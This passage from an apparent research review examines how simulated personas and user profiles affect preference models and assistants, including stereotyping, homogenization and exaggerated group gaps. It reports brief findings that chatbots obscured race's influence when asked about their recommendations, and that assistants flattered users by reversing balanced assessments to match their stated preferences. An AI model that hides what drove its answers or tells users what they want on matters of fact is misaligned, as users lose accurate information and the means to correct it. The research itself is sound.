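A developer can avoid demographic profiles by inferring a description from the user's choices. *SynthesizeMe!* first has a language model guess which of two responses a user preferred and explain why, without any information about the user. It discards explanations that led to a wrong guess and keeps the set that best helps the model predict some of the user's other choices. The model then writes a persona from these explanations. Finally, *SynthesizeMe!* selects a few of the user's past choices as examples to accompany the persona.

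The researchers compared this with demographic profiles for 378 PRISM participants. They kept only response pairs on which five automated judges strongly disagreed, the hard cases where information about the user should matter most. The table shows how often Llama models of three sizes, used as judges without further training, picked the response that the participant preferred.

| Information about the user | 3 billion | 8 billion | 70 billion |
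|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Demographic profile | 55.0% | 54.1% | 53.9% |
| Inferred persona | 52.2% | 55.0% | 53.8% |
| Inferred persona and examples | 52.1% | 55.2% | 57.0% |
| Examples only | 51.7% | 54.9% | 57.8% |

For the two smaller models, the rows with inferred personas use persona-writing instructions that the researchers had optimized with the largest model. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.25 points.

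The study concludes that interactions are more useful than demographics. For the largest model, this was true of the past choices themselves, but personas inferred from them did no better than demographic profiles. The smallest model did best with demographics. The inferred personas may also have been rather generic. GPT-4o-mini rated 56% of the largest model's personas as strongly matching what the participant had said they wanted from a chatbot, but it gave the same rating to 46 to 47% of randomly matched pairs.

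All of these judges did worse than an ordinary reward model trained on real choices from PRISM, which reached 62 to 64% accuracy with no information about individual users. Adding inferred personas changed that model's accuracy by about a point at most. Demographic profiles also added little, at best 3.3 points. Demographics may matter little to people's choices between chatbot responses, or the judges may have used them badly, for example by applying stereotypes, and accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations.

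### How FSPO builds its users

FSPO combines a synthetic dataset with a method for learning a user's preferences from a few choices. Singh and colleagues generated 1.378 million examples for three tasks: reviews in a user's style, explanations for different levels of education, and general questions. The relevant task here is the third, Roleplay, which has 1,500 personas, 30 for each combination of age, location and gender.

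GPT-4o wrote some questions that anyone might ask and others tied to a trait, such as an elderly person's question about retirement. Language models then listed several viewpoints on each question and wrote a response for each viewpoint. For a question about learning to cook, one response might recommend videos and another a recipe book.

GPT-4o next chose between pairs of responses on behalf of each persona. If the persona's description didn't contain enough information to decide, GPT-4o picked a response at random and added a detail to the description that would lead to the same choice in future. Once the descriptions were complete, it labelled the pairs again. Singh and colleagues also regenerated data when users disagreed with one another too much.

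They then trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. It takes up to eight of a user's choices and learns to favour the response that user prefers on another question. The finished model doesn't require the user's age or gender. In one version, it first writes a description of the user from their choices, then answers using that description.

### The reply to the stereotype objection

Singh and colleagues respond to the worry that simulated users will be stereotypes. They argue that a persona can end up with any combination of preferences, because GPT-4o makes some choices at random and then changes the persona to fit. N pairs give 2^N combinations, including many that GPT-4o would never have guessed from the person's age and gender.

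But GPT-4o chooses at random only if it classifies the description as insufficient. Singh and colleagues suggest that cooking videos suit younger, more technically minded people and that recipe books may suit older ones. If GPT-4o makes the same association, it chooses by age instead of at random.

Suppose that 60% of younger people and 40% of older people prefer the video, and that GPT-4o chooses by age alone for a share f of the personas in each group and at random for the rest. The simulated gap between the groups is then f. It matches the real gap of 20 points if f is 20%, but grows to 60 points if f is 60%. If f is zero, the simulated gap disappears. Random choices therefore reduce group differences whether or not those differences are real.

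The best evidence for the reply is a measurement that Singh and colleagues made for another purpose. They repeatedly sampled GPT-4o's choice for the same persona and pair, and used entropy to measure how unpredictable it was. Before they added details to the personas, the average entropy was 0.64. An even split would give 0.69, and a steady 66–34 split would give 0.64. Age, gender and location can't have fully settled more than about 8% of these choices, because a fully settled choice has zero entropy. Even if every lean followed a stereotype and two groups always leaned in opposite directions, the average gap between them would be at most about 32 percentage points.

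That limits how stereotyped the initial labels could be, though a 32-point gap would still be a large exaggeration if the real gap were 5 points. After Singh and colleagues added the details, the entropy fell to 0.13, equivalent to a 97–3 split. Each persona had become almost perfectly consistent, but this doesn't show whether the added details followed stereotypes.

GPT-4o wrote those details knowing the persona's age, gender and location. Singh and colleagues offer sample personas as evidence of diversity. One is a 51-year-old Asian woman whose paintings reflect her cultural heritage and who is interested in traditional medicine. Another is a 46-year-old Asian woman interested in Feng Shui. Two examples are weak evidence, but their themes resemble those that audits of simulated self-descriptions have found. Counting such themes across all 1,500 personas would be easy.

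### FSPO's results with simulated and real people

On questions and simulated users not seen in training, GPT-4o preferred FSPO's answer to the original Llama model's 82.6% of the time. The version that first writes a description of the user won 90.3% of the time, nearly as often as a model given the true persona (90.9%). GPT-4o judged these answers using the same kind of persona that had produced the training labels, so if the personas contain stereotypes, a model that learns those stereotypes will score well.

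The study with real people avoids this problem. Singh and colleagues recruited 50 participants through Prolific, evenly split by gender and continent. Each participant first chose between responses to nine questions, then compared FSPO's answers with a rival model's on 11 more. FSPO won 68.2% of comparisons with the original model and 72.3% with a model trained on the preferred responses. The researchers kept length, formatting and the number of viewpoints similar, so FSPO couldn't win just by writing more.

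The results don't show how much of that success comes from personalization. In the simulated test, a model trained on everyone's preferences together, without any of the user's own choices, beat the original model 72.4% of the time. That is 22 points above 50%, compared with 33 points for FSPO. The human study did not include a model of this kind. A stricter test would show participants two FSPO answers, one based on their own choices and one on another participant's.

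Singh and colleagues also ran their method on PRISM, where it predicted 82.8% of held-out choices, compared with 61.7% for a model trained on pooled preferences. This appears to test the method on real choices, not a model trained on FSPO's synthetic ones. The figure may also overstate how well the method learns individual tastes. A PRISM participant who rated four responses to one prompt produces six pairs, so if the model was given the participant's preferences for A over B and B over C, it could infer a preference for A over C without any information about their tastes.

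The human study shows that a model trained on simulated choices can write answers that real people like, but it doesn't measure stereotyping, because the results are averaged over all participants. FSPO could have won 80% of comparisons for participants who were typical of their group and 50% for the rest, and still averaged 68%. The study's fifty participants, drawn from several continents, are too few to check whether this happened.

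Singh and colleagues chose questions asking for recommendations about travel, films and similar subjects. They left out questions about values, where they considered amplified biases more harmful. In survey studies, however, questions about politics and gender roles produced the largest exaggerations. Good results on a question about weekend plans in San Francisco are therefore weak evidence of how a model would do on a more personal question, such as how to handle a family quarrel.

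FSPO could take a demographic shortcut indirectly. The model doesn't receive a user's age, but someone who chooses the recipe book might resemble one of the older personas. If the model has learned that older personas also dislike new technology, it could give that person duller advice about phones.

### Training one model on real and simulated labels

None of these five studies compares how much weight the same reward model gives to group membership when trained on persona-conditioned labels and when trained on real labels from the same groups. PERSONA and FSPO supply simulated labels and PRISM supplies real ones, but their users and prompts also differ, so a difference between models trained on them could come from the labels, the users or the prompts.

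In this experiment, a language model would play real participants and judge the same responses they did. The researcher would then train two copies of one reward model on identical profiles, prompts and responses, one with the participants' labels and the other with the simulated labels.

To measure the weight of a group, the researcher would change one line of a profile, for instance from religious to secular, and leave everything else alone. For responses A and B, the effect of the change is

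$$\Delta = \left[r(A, u_{\text{rel}}) - r(B, u_{\text{rel}})\right] - \left[r(A, u_{\text{sec}}) - r(B, u_{\text{sec}})\right]$$

where u is the profile. Suppose the model trained on real labels gives A a 60% chance for the religious profile and 40% for the secular one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, Δ is 0.81. If the model trained on simulated labels gives 80% and 20%, Δ is 2.77, or 3.4 times as large.

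A religious profile should raise the reward of some responses and lower that of others, so these effects could cancel out when averaged over pairs. The researcher could instead plot the simulated version's effects against the real version's. A slope above 1 would mean that the simulated version exaggerates differences, and a negative slope would mean that it reverses them. Large effects in the simulated version on pairs where the real version shows none would be invented differences.

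Some differences would arise by chance. Training two models on separate halves of the real labels would show how much their slopes vary when all the labels come from people. Training another model on simulated labels, with the profiles shuffled among participants, would show how large an effect appears when profiles carry no information.

The researcher should then give both models a few real choices made by people who aren't in either model's training data, and count how many choices are needed before changing the religion line no longer reverses the prediction. This would test compression, which theory suggests could do more harm than an inflated gap. It would also show whether people who differ from their group's stereotype need to supply more choices than people who fit it.

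PRISM may be large enough for a first attempt, since estimating a group's weight takes far less data than modelling each person. If 200 religious and 200 secular participants each judged two relevant pairs, the estimated gap between the groups would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. The test could then detect a real gap of 20 points, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 5 points from no gap. Survey studies found some of the most striking invented differences where the real gaps were small, so a convincing test would need new data, with many members of each group judging the same responses.

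## Tests of assistants that are told or infer who the user is

Users see an assistant's answers, not the scores that a reward model assigns. A demographic shortcut appears in those answers if, for example, two students who differ only in race get different university recommendations. Several research teams have tested for this by giving assistants a user's identity, or clues to it, and comparing the answers. As far as is publicly known, most of these assistants were not trained on persona-conditioned labels. Their shortcuts could come from ordinary training text, instruction tuning or the prompt. The tests therefore show what shortcuts look like in use, but not how much simulated users contribute to them.

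### When a user's background should matter

A difference between the answers two groups receive is not enough to prove stereotyping. Some users want answers that reflect their background. A Black student may want to hear about historically Black universities, and a nine-year-old needs a simpler explanation of inflation than her mother does. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, treat a remark such as "keep in mind, I am Black" as a request to take race into account. Also, when an assistant knows only a user's group, the group's average is its best guess.

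Adaptation differs from stereotyping in that the assistant's answer changes when evidence from the user contradicts the average for the user's group. Suppose an assistant knows that Carol goes to church every week, and suggests that her pastor might mediate in the quarrel with her brother. Carol then mentions that a pastor once tried this in another family dispute and made it worse. The assistant should now drop the suggestion, and if it doesn't, it is relying on the stereotype rather than adapting to Carol.

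A fair version of this test needs a comparison group, because the remark should make the suggestion less likely for anyone. Suppose the assistant suggests a religious mediator to 70% of users with religious profiles and 10% of users with secular ones. If the figures fall to 15% and 5% after both groups make the same remark, the gap shrinks from 60 points to 10, and the assistant is mostly relying on the remark instead of the label. If they fall only to 60% and 5%, the gap is still 55 points, and the assistant is giving the label more weight than what users have said about themselves. None of the studies discussed below ran this full comparison, but some tested parts of it.

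### Recommendations that follow race

Kantharuban and colleagues sent about 120,000 invented requests to seven chatbots, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The requests asked for help choosing a university, or a neighbourhood in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some stated the user's race. Others hinted at it through dialect or by mentioning something associated with a racial group, such as volunteering for a particular organisation. The rest gave no clue. The researchers scored each answer by the average share of people of the user's race in the recommended places. For a Black user, an answer recommending three neighbourhoods where 10%, 30% and 50% of residents are Black would score 30%.

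Stating the user's race had the largest effect on this score. The associated interests had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had very little. White users, however, got much the same recommendations whether or not they mentioned race. The default answers already suited them, while other users had to say more about themselves to get an equally close match. Leaving race out of the prompt therefore removes the stereotypes but doesn't make the recommendations neutral.

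Users who stated their race also got a narrow choice. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to Black users contained only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents, compared with over 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. When requests varied only in dialect, the explanations given to Black users stressed subway and bus connections, those given to Hispanic users stressed bike lanes, and those given to Asian users stressed access by car. When the researchers asked the chatbots whether race had influenced the recommendations, the replies obscured its influence, which makes that influence hard for users to correct.

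A high share of Black residents could mean that the chatbot gave a Black user what they wanted or that it stereotyped them, and the score can't distinguish the two because no real users judged the recommendations. The hinted requests look like better evidence of a shortcut because nobody asked for race to matter, although someone who volunteers for an organisation in mostly Black neighbourhoods might reasonably want to live near it, whatever their race. A researcher could test for the shortcut by adding evidence that conflicts with the inference, such as a Black user's wish to live near relatives in a mostly Asian neighbourhood.

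### Age and gender in a voice

A speech model can hear clues to a user's age and gender that a text model never receives. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) tested eight speech models. Following Kantharuban and colleagues, it counted adaptation as appropriate only when the user asked for it. In its stereotype test, the model heard a speaker, then chose between a continuation that fitted a stereotype about the speaker's group and one that went against it. Some prompts also stated the speaker's age or gender in writing.

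The written label affected the models' choices much more than the voice did. On average, it raised the share of stereotyped choices by 20 percentage points for elderly speakers, 9 for younger ones, 5 for women and 3 for men. Failure to recognise the speaker's group from the voice doesn't fully explain this. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni recognised elderly speakers 88% of the time, but it chose the stereotyped continuation for them only 53% of the time from the voice alone, compared with 85% when the prompt stated their age. This supports the conjecture that a label seems relevant because someone chose to state it. Replacing the recording with a transcript changed the choices only slightly, so most of the stereotyping probably comes from the text model inside the speech model.

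The same labels also improved adaptation the user had requested. In one test, models had to choose between otherwise identical products for men and women, such as razors, based on the speaker's voice. They chose correctly for 66% of female speakers and 51% of male speakers, compared with 50% expected from guessing. With a written label, they nearly always chose correctly. Developers who add labels to a prompt to make an assistant more helpful may therefore also make it stereotype more on questions where the label is irrelevant.

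Requiring users to request adaptation makes scoring easier, but the rule is too strict as general advice. A child who asks why the sky is blue shouldn't have to request an answer suited to a child. Ambilduke and colleagues also used synthetic voices in these tests, and real voices may carry different cues.

### Profiles, conversations and the group's centre

*Alignment by Stereotyping* compares giving a model a short profile of the user with giving it a conversation. For each of their 1,000 World Values Survey respondents, Zhong and colleagues had seven models answer the 55 survey questions under three conditions. In the first, the model received no information about the person. In the second, it received a profile with attributes such as age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. In the third, it received a conversation in which a simulated user with the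 same profile asked for career or investment advice.

The table shows the correlation, across the questions, between the simulated answers and the person's real ones. It also gives the gap ratio and the homogenization rate, which rises as simulated answers cluster around the group's centre.

| Model | Fit: none | Fit: profile | Fit: conversation | Rate: profile | Rate: conversation | Gap ratio: profile | Gap ratio: conversation |
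|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 28% | 20% | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 55% | 44% | 1.03 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 69% | 47% | 1.40 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 83% | 72% | 1.46 | 1.10 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 67% | 52% | 1.77 | 1.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 80% | 40% | 1.40 | 0.94 |
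| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 81% | 32% | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Profiles improved the fit for five of the seven models, by 0.03 to 0.27. The gains were largest for Llama 70B and QwQ, whose answers fitted people worst without a profile. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these models depend heavily on stereotypes. But any description of a person might have made the answers more lifelike. Swapping profiles between respondents would show how much of the gain depends on having the right one.

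With a profile, the same five models had homogenization rates between 55% and 83%, compared with the human baseline of about 50%. Zhong and colleagues take this as proof that the better fit comes from pulling people towards their group's centre. But best guesses from the profile would also score far above 50%, so the rate alone is not enough to tell whether they are right.

The gap ratio is better evidence, since best guesses would leave it at 1. Four models exaggerated the gaps by 40 to 77%, and Llama 70B by a negligible 3%. GPT-5.1 slightly understated them, so its homogenization rate of 81% is compatible with sensible guesses. DeepSeek-V3 had a similar rate, 80%, but clearly exaggerated the gaps. Even the larger ratios may be partly due to the single-answer format.

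### Whether conversation restores the individual

Replacing the profile with a conversation lowered the homogenization rate for all seven models, from an average of 66% to 44%, and also lowered all seven gap ratios. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a short list of labels leads a model to draw on a group prototype, while a conversation presents the same facts alongside details about the individual.

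However, GPT-5 invented those details. It wrote the simulated user's messages from the profile, so the conversation contained no further information about the real respondent. Invented details can move an answer away from the group's centre, but they can bring it closer to the real person's answer only by luck. The fit scores support this, since four of the seven models fitted the respondents worse after the conversation than they had with no information.

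Other measurements in the study also cast doubt on whether conversation preserves individuality. In five models, answers lay closer on average to the group's centre after a conversation than after a profile, even though the homogenization rate moved the other way. In six models, members of the same group also became more alike. Only GPT-5.1 moved towards greater individuality on all the measures, and its fit still fell.

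The model was also told to tailor its answer to the user's situation when given a profile, but to adopt the user's perspective when given a conversation. This change in wording could explain some of the difference in results.

Longer conversations affected the models very differently. GPT-5.1's homogenization rate in the career conversations was 85% after one turn and 81% after three, then fell to 24% after five. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell more gradually, from 62% to 37%, while the larger Qwen model's fell only slightly, from 77% to 73%. The user's first message already contained 71% of the demographic words, so the later changes probably came from the other text that accumulated.

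Zhong and colleagues checked the result on real people using 80 conversations from PRISM. In three of four models, the answers lay further from the group's centre after the conversation than after a profile. This is more encouraging than the main experiment because real conversations do contain information about the individual. But the check measures only distance from the centre, and an answer can move away from it without moving towards the person.

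In a smaller experiment, Zhong and colleagues added true statements about each respondent's values to the profile, such as that the user strongly values family. GPT-5.1's homogenization rate rose from 81% to 93%, which they interpret as stronger stereotyping. But true information should make the answers more accurate, and removing errors can also bring answers closer to the centre. They don't report accuracy for this condition, so the increase could reflect either better or worse personalization.

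### Stereotyped remarks and stated identity

An assistant may also guess a user's group from remarks about other things. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 14,000 constructed conversations. After an introduction, the user asked for advice in six rounds, mentioning foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. These were neutral in some conversations, such as bread or watching movies, and matched a stereotype in others, such as miso soup for Asian users or beer for men.

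When users hadn't stated their identity, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of their answers to direct questions such as "What is my race?" To look for inferences the models didn't state, Neplenbroek and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the user's group from the model's internal activity. For Google's Gemma 2, the probe predicted that the user was Asian in 99% of conversations with stereotypically Asian remarks, compared with 7% of neutral ones. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 25% and 0%.

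Because a probe shows only that information is present, Neplenbroek and colleagues used indirect questions to test whether the model uses it. The user's group could affect the answers to these questions without being their subject. For example, when a user made stereotypically Asian remarks and then asked for a story about a festival from their culture, Llama's story featured Korean street food and K-pop.

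The conversations most relevant to the contradiction test are those in which the user first stated one identity and then made remarks that fitted a stereotype of another group, such as a man who asked about clothing design. The user's clear statement did not always outweigh a stereotype about hobbies. Gemma's answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often after these remarks than after neutral ones. With Llama, the probe predicted the wrong gender for the user in up to 39% of conversations.

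Neplenbroek and colleagues put the statement first, so they did not test what happens when a user corrects the assistant later. A correction in the latest message might work better, since the model would have just read it.

The researchers tested a technical remedy called steering, which adds the probe's weights for a chosen group to the model's internal activity. Steering worked well when it was towards the user's stated identity. When the user had stated none, the researchers steered towards "no information", and the answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. The remedy therefore works best when the developer knows the user's group, but many users never state it.

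### Invented profiles

Assistants that remember users can store guesses about them as if they were facts. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) gave 12 models three facts about a user, then had them complete tasks such as writing a dating profile, choosing a birthday gift and describing the user's apartment. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the 143,616 claims they made about users by how well the three facts supported them. A human annotator checked a sample of 400 and agreed with Claude 95% of the time on whether a claim went too far.

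Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims went beyond the evidence. About a quarter of these were stereotypes, which made up 10.5% of all claims on average, while 31.1% of all claims had no basis. Bad personalization therefore does not always come from demographic stereotypes. Unsupported claims made up 27% of claims in the gift task and 58% in the apartment task, which is unsurprising because describing an unknown apartment requires inventing details.

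The models' claims went beyond the evidence 44.8% of the time for personas who fitted a stereotype, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga, and 37.0% of the time for those who defied one, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting. All 12 models showed this difference. Models may guess less when facts don't fit a familiar type, though the two sets of personas also differed in other ways.

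Sun and colleagues then ran eight rounds of conversation with two personas and had each model keep a record of the user. GPT-5.5's record grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125. The researchers found no case where a model withdrew an inference because the user had contradicted it. For example, GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" in its record after the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun". But the prompt had told the models to keep earlier attributes, and two personas are too few to estimate how often this would happen in a real product.

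### Narrower advice

A shortcut can also affect what an assistant leaves out. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, combined 100 requests for advice with 50 personas and pooled about 20 possible recommendations for each request. They then marked which of these would be useful to each persona. Their measure is the share of the useful options that the assistant recommends:

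$$\text{useful-item recall} = \frac{|C \cap A|}{|A|}$$

C is the set of options in the assistant's answer, and A is the set that would be useful to the user. If eight options would be useful and the answer includes four of them, the recall is 50%.

Adding a profile lowered the recall of all 13 models, from an average of 81% to 43%. Adding a record of past conversations instead lowered the average to 55%. The size of the drop from the profile is uncertain, because its effect was apparently only about 5 points in a separate analysis of 200 combinations of request and persona. A shorter list also isn't necessarily worse, since some users would rather have three good suggestions than ten.

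Which options disappeared is more relevant to stereotyping. For each option, Wang and colleagues compared how often the assistant wrongly omitted it for people with some attribute and for everyone else:

$$\text{exclusion difference} = P(\text{omitted} \mid \text{has attribute}) - P(\text{omitted} \mid \text{lacks attribute})$$

An omission counts as wrong only if the option would have been useful to the person. These omissions varied with gender, age and physical health. Suppose weight training would help both a 70-year-old woman and a 30-year-old man, but the assistant suggests it only to him. The woman loses a useful option because of her age or gender, and she can't tell from the answer she gets that anything is missing. But the judgments about which options were useful came partly from a language model, so its stereotypes could affect the result. If it classified weight training as useless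 for older women, the omission wouldn't count as wrong.

Asking the assistant to consider first whether it needed the profile helped only a little. When GPT-5.4 mini had both a profile and past conversations, the instruction raised its recall from 39% to 45%, well below the 87% it reached with neither. The instruction was much better at stopping assistants from mentioning irrelevant personal details, so a developer who checks only for such mentions could miss the narrower advice.

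Wang and colleagues also tested whether answers follow an individual's stated preference. When they reversed the preference in the profile, 94.8% of the responses switched sides. The assistants were using the profile, but the questions called for a balanced answer, and an assistant that reverses its assessment to match the user is flattering them. Good personalization requires following the user's stated preferences on matters of taste, but doing so on matters of fact can make the answer worse.

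The new preference also replaced the old one, so the rest of the prompt may not have contradicted it. Carol's case is harder because her churchgoing would still be in the profile when she explained why she didn't want a pastor involved.

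## Trials of richer descriptions, backstories and interviews

Longer descriptions do not reliably help a model play a user. A model given only Carol's age, town and churchgoing has to guess the rest from the groups she belongs to, so a developer might add more details about her. But Taday Morocho and colleagues found that personas with several attributes gave no clear overall improvement over using no persona, and often made the answers worse.

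The source of the extra detail matters a lot. A developer can present the same facts differently, let a model invent new ones, or collect them from real people. Most trials test whether the simulated answers match real ones better, without measuring the gap between groups. A better match could come from correcting some other error, so only a few of the results are direct evidence about exaggeration.

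### Rewording the same facts

For *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz and colleagues tested nine types of prompt on five instruction-tuned models. They assigned the role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), in the third person, or through a short interview in which the persona has already answered questions about race and gender. They indicated the demographic group with a plain label, a label and its category, or a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia".

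Interviews and names made the models' self-descriptions much less stereotyped. The researchers counted the words that distinguish a group's texts from those of White or male personas. For Llama 3.3 70B playing a Hispanic man, their regression predicts about 32 such words with a direct label, 21 with the interview format and 18 with a name. For the smaller OLMo 2 7B, the corresponding counts are about 8, 5 and 4. A larger OLMo model wrote 72% of its self-descriptions in a language other than English when the prompt directly labelled it Hispanic, and the interview format removed this error.

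Survey answers improved far less. The interview format brought four of the five models closer to the group's real answers, but by at most 0.019 on a distance measure where random answers score about 0.25. Names made no significant difference in three models, helped one and hurt one. A prompt can therefore remove much of the stereotyped wording while hardly changing the opinions the models express.

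Names may reduce stereotyping partly because models don't recognise the group they are meant to signal. In Tonneau and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 usually failed to recognise Black users from a name. Lutz and colleagues used the surname "Jeanbaptiste" to signal a Black American, but some models assumed the person lived in France. They also pooled ten surnames per group, so a stereotype that a model attached to only one surname was less likely to count as characteristic of the whole group.

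The interview format isn't dependable either. In Occhipinti and colleagues' rating study, instruction-tuned models matched all 16 groups less closely when given a profile in that format. Gemma 3 27B sometimes dropped the role and answered as an AI assistant. It did so every time for some combinations of prompt and group, especially nonbinary personas in the interview format, which would leave a developer with no usable labels for those combinations. Rewording is easy and seems worth trying where a persona writes critiques or reasons, but there is little evidence that it makes choices less stereotyped.

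### Details that a model invents

A model can turn a short list of attributes into a full character for a fraction of a cent. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared four types of persona with increasing amounts of model-written detail. The simulated results moved further from real votes as the amount of that detail increased. A sentiment analysis suggests that the personas' tone is part of the reason, which fits Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' finding that simulated self-descriptions are more positive than real ones. The error in the overall result may not reflect exaggeration, though, because shifting every group in the same direction could also produce it.

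In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models sets of answers to a 24-question personality test and asked them to invent a person who would answer that way, including the person's gender, politics and sexual orientation. The answers came from 826 simulated test-takers. The researchers then changed the answers to produce the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait that covers hostility and disregard for rules.

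With the original answers, GPT-4o made 29% of the people nonbinary and 35% politically progressive. With psychoticism set to its maximum, those figures rose to 89% and 98%. GPT-3.5 made fewer than 1% nonbinary in both conditions, so not all models make this association. Amidei and colleagues had no real people with these test scores to compare against, but no plausible population is 89% nonbinary. The experiment used more than 80,000 invented people and cost about $450 in computing fees.

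Invented details can be stereotyped even if the model draws sensible conclusions from each one. Suppose, for example, that 40% of churchgoing women and no secular women attend a Bible study group. Suppose also that 70% of attendees prefer the response about forgiveness, compared with 40% of the other women. Then 52% of churchgoing women and 40% of secular women actually prefer that response, a gap of 12 percentage points.

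Now a model writes the profiles, and it gives a Bible study group to 80% of the churchgoing women. A second model labels the responses using the exact relationship between attendance and preferences. The share for churchgoing women rises to 64%, and the gap doubles to 24 points. The profiles look more individual than before, and the labelling is correct. A developer could avoid this error by drawing the detail from a survey that recorded religion and Bible study together, so that only 40% of the churchgoing profiles included a group.

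Invented details also add no information about the real Carol. The conversations that GPT-5 wrote for Zhong and colleagues have the same limitation.

### Stories written before the label

Anthology, a method that Moon and colleagues published in 2024, starts with a life story and then works out the narrator's group, whereas the usual approach is to give a model a group and ask it for details.

The method prompts a base model to write a first-person backstory, using an open request such as "Tell me about yourself" that specifies no group. After people remove the incoherent stories, the model answers a demographic questionnaire as each remaining narrator, which gives a probability for each attribute.

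Moon and colleagues then match the stories to real survey respondents. They score each pairing by multiplying the probabilities that the narrator has each of the respondent's attributes. If a narrator has a 90% chance of being a woman, an 80% chance of being over 50 and a 50% chance of being a Democrat, the score for a 54-year-old Democratic woman is 0.36. The researchers either choose the one-to-one assignment with the highest total score or give each respondent their best-scoring story. Finally, the model reads each matched story and answers the survey as its narrator.

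When the model writes the story first, the details don't have to follow from a label. This may explain why backstories do better than other model-written detail, though I know of no test that changes only the order. A stereotype can still enter through the questionnaire. If the model decides that a narrator who sings in a gospel choir must be Black, the Black respondents will include too many gospel singers. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) found a related problem with personas drawn from behavioural data, where errors in inferring demographics put personas in the wrong groups and made the simulation less accurate.

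### Answering as a member

*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) extended Anthology to longer stories. A base model answers a series of open interview questions, and another model rejects answers that contradict earlier ones or contain stray text such as computer code. The researchers produced about 40,000 stories this way. They wanted to know whether a persona answers as a member of its group would, or as an outsider imagines a member would.

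The researchers used surveys in which American Democrats and Republicans judged both parties. In one, they rated each party on traits such as morality and intelligence. The hostility gap is the difference between the two groups' ratings of the same party. In another, people guessed how the other party's supporters had rated each party. The perception gap is the difference between those guesses and the actual ratings. Real people usually overestimate how extreme the other side's ratings are.

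Each value in the table is the simulated gap divided by the real one, so 1 means the two match. The values use the figures listed under Democrats for hostility and under Republicans for perception. The label columns show results for prompts that gave the demographics as questions and answers.

| Base model | Hostility: labels | Hostility: Anthology | Hostility: long story | Perception: labels | Perception: Anthology | Perception: long story |
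|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.12 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 2.47 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.47 | −0.65 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 3.76 | 1.80 | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 3.81 | 0.69 | 0.90 |

With labels alone, every model understated the hostility gap, so backstories helped by widening it. Labels alone inflated the perception gap to 2.5–3.8 times its real size in three models and reversed it in Llama. Long backstories brought four of the five models within 15% of the real perception gap. This result is the most direct evidence that backstories can reduce exaggeration.

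The details in a life story may not account for all of the reduction in exaggeration. When Kang and colleagues rewrote the same demographic labels as a short first-person biography, adding no new information about the person, Qwen2.5's perception ratio fell from 3.81 to 0.62. A long story brought the ratio closer to 1, but the short biography had already removed much of the exaggeration. The same rewrite hardly changed the ratios of Qwen2 and Llama.

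The evidence that personas answer as group members is also incomplete. Kang and colleagues compared the simulated answers with real partisans' answers, but they didn't collect outsiders' imitations of partisans, as Wang and colleagues did for other groups. A well-informed outsider might know that partisans dislike each other and overestimate each other's hostility. The models' training data may also have included these results, since the original studies appeared between 2020 and 2023.

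The study also tested GPT-4o with a version of Park and colleagues' method, in which simulated experts first summarise the persona's outlook. Its hostility gap for Democrats was 0.77 times the real one, closer than that of most of the base models. But its answers had only 0.47 times the real spread, which a developer who looked only at the gap would miss. This figure comes from dividing the gap by Cohen's d, the gap measured in standard deviations. If the groups were of equal size, party would explain 77% of the variation in GPT-4o's answers, compared with 55% in people's.

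With long stories, the base models had spreads between 0.95 and 1.38 times the real one. The stories don't explain this, because the same calculation gives 1.27 to 1.51 times with labels alone. The difference from GPT-4o probably comes more from using base models, though GPT-4o was also prompted differently.

In further tests with Mistral-Small, longer stories and a larger pool of stories both improved the match with real answers. Rejecting inconsistent text reduced the distance from real answers by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans. Backstories need no participants, so they are much cheaper than interviews. But the prompt for every label has to include the story, so backstories cost more to run than short profiles.

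### Interviews and survey records

Park and colleagues (2024) built simulated versions of about 1,000 real Americans from self-reports that included two-hour interviews. The simulations reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. For example, if someone repeats 80% of their answers, a simulation with that score would match 68% of that person's answers.

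Park and colleagues also reported that accuracy varied less across racial and ideological groups when the model was given interviews instead of demographic descriptions. This helps groups that the model had represented badly, but the model could still exaggerate differences between groups. A model that always gives each group's majority answer can be equally accurate for two groups and still widen the gap between their answers.

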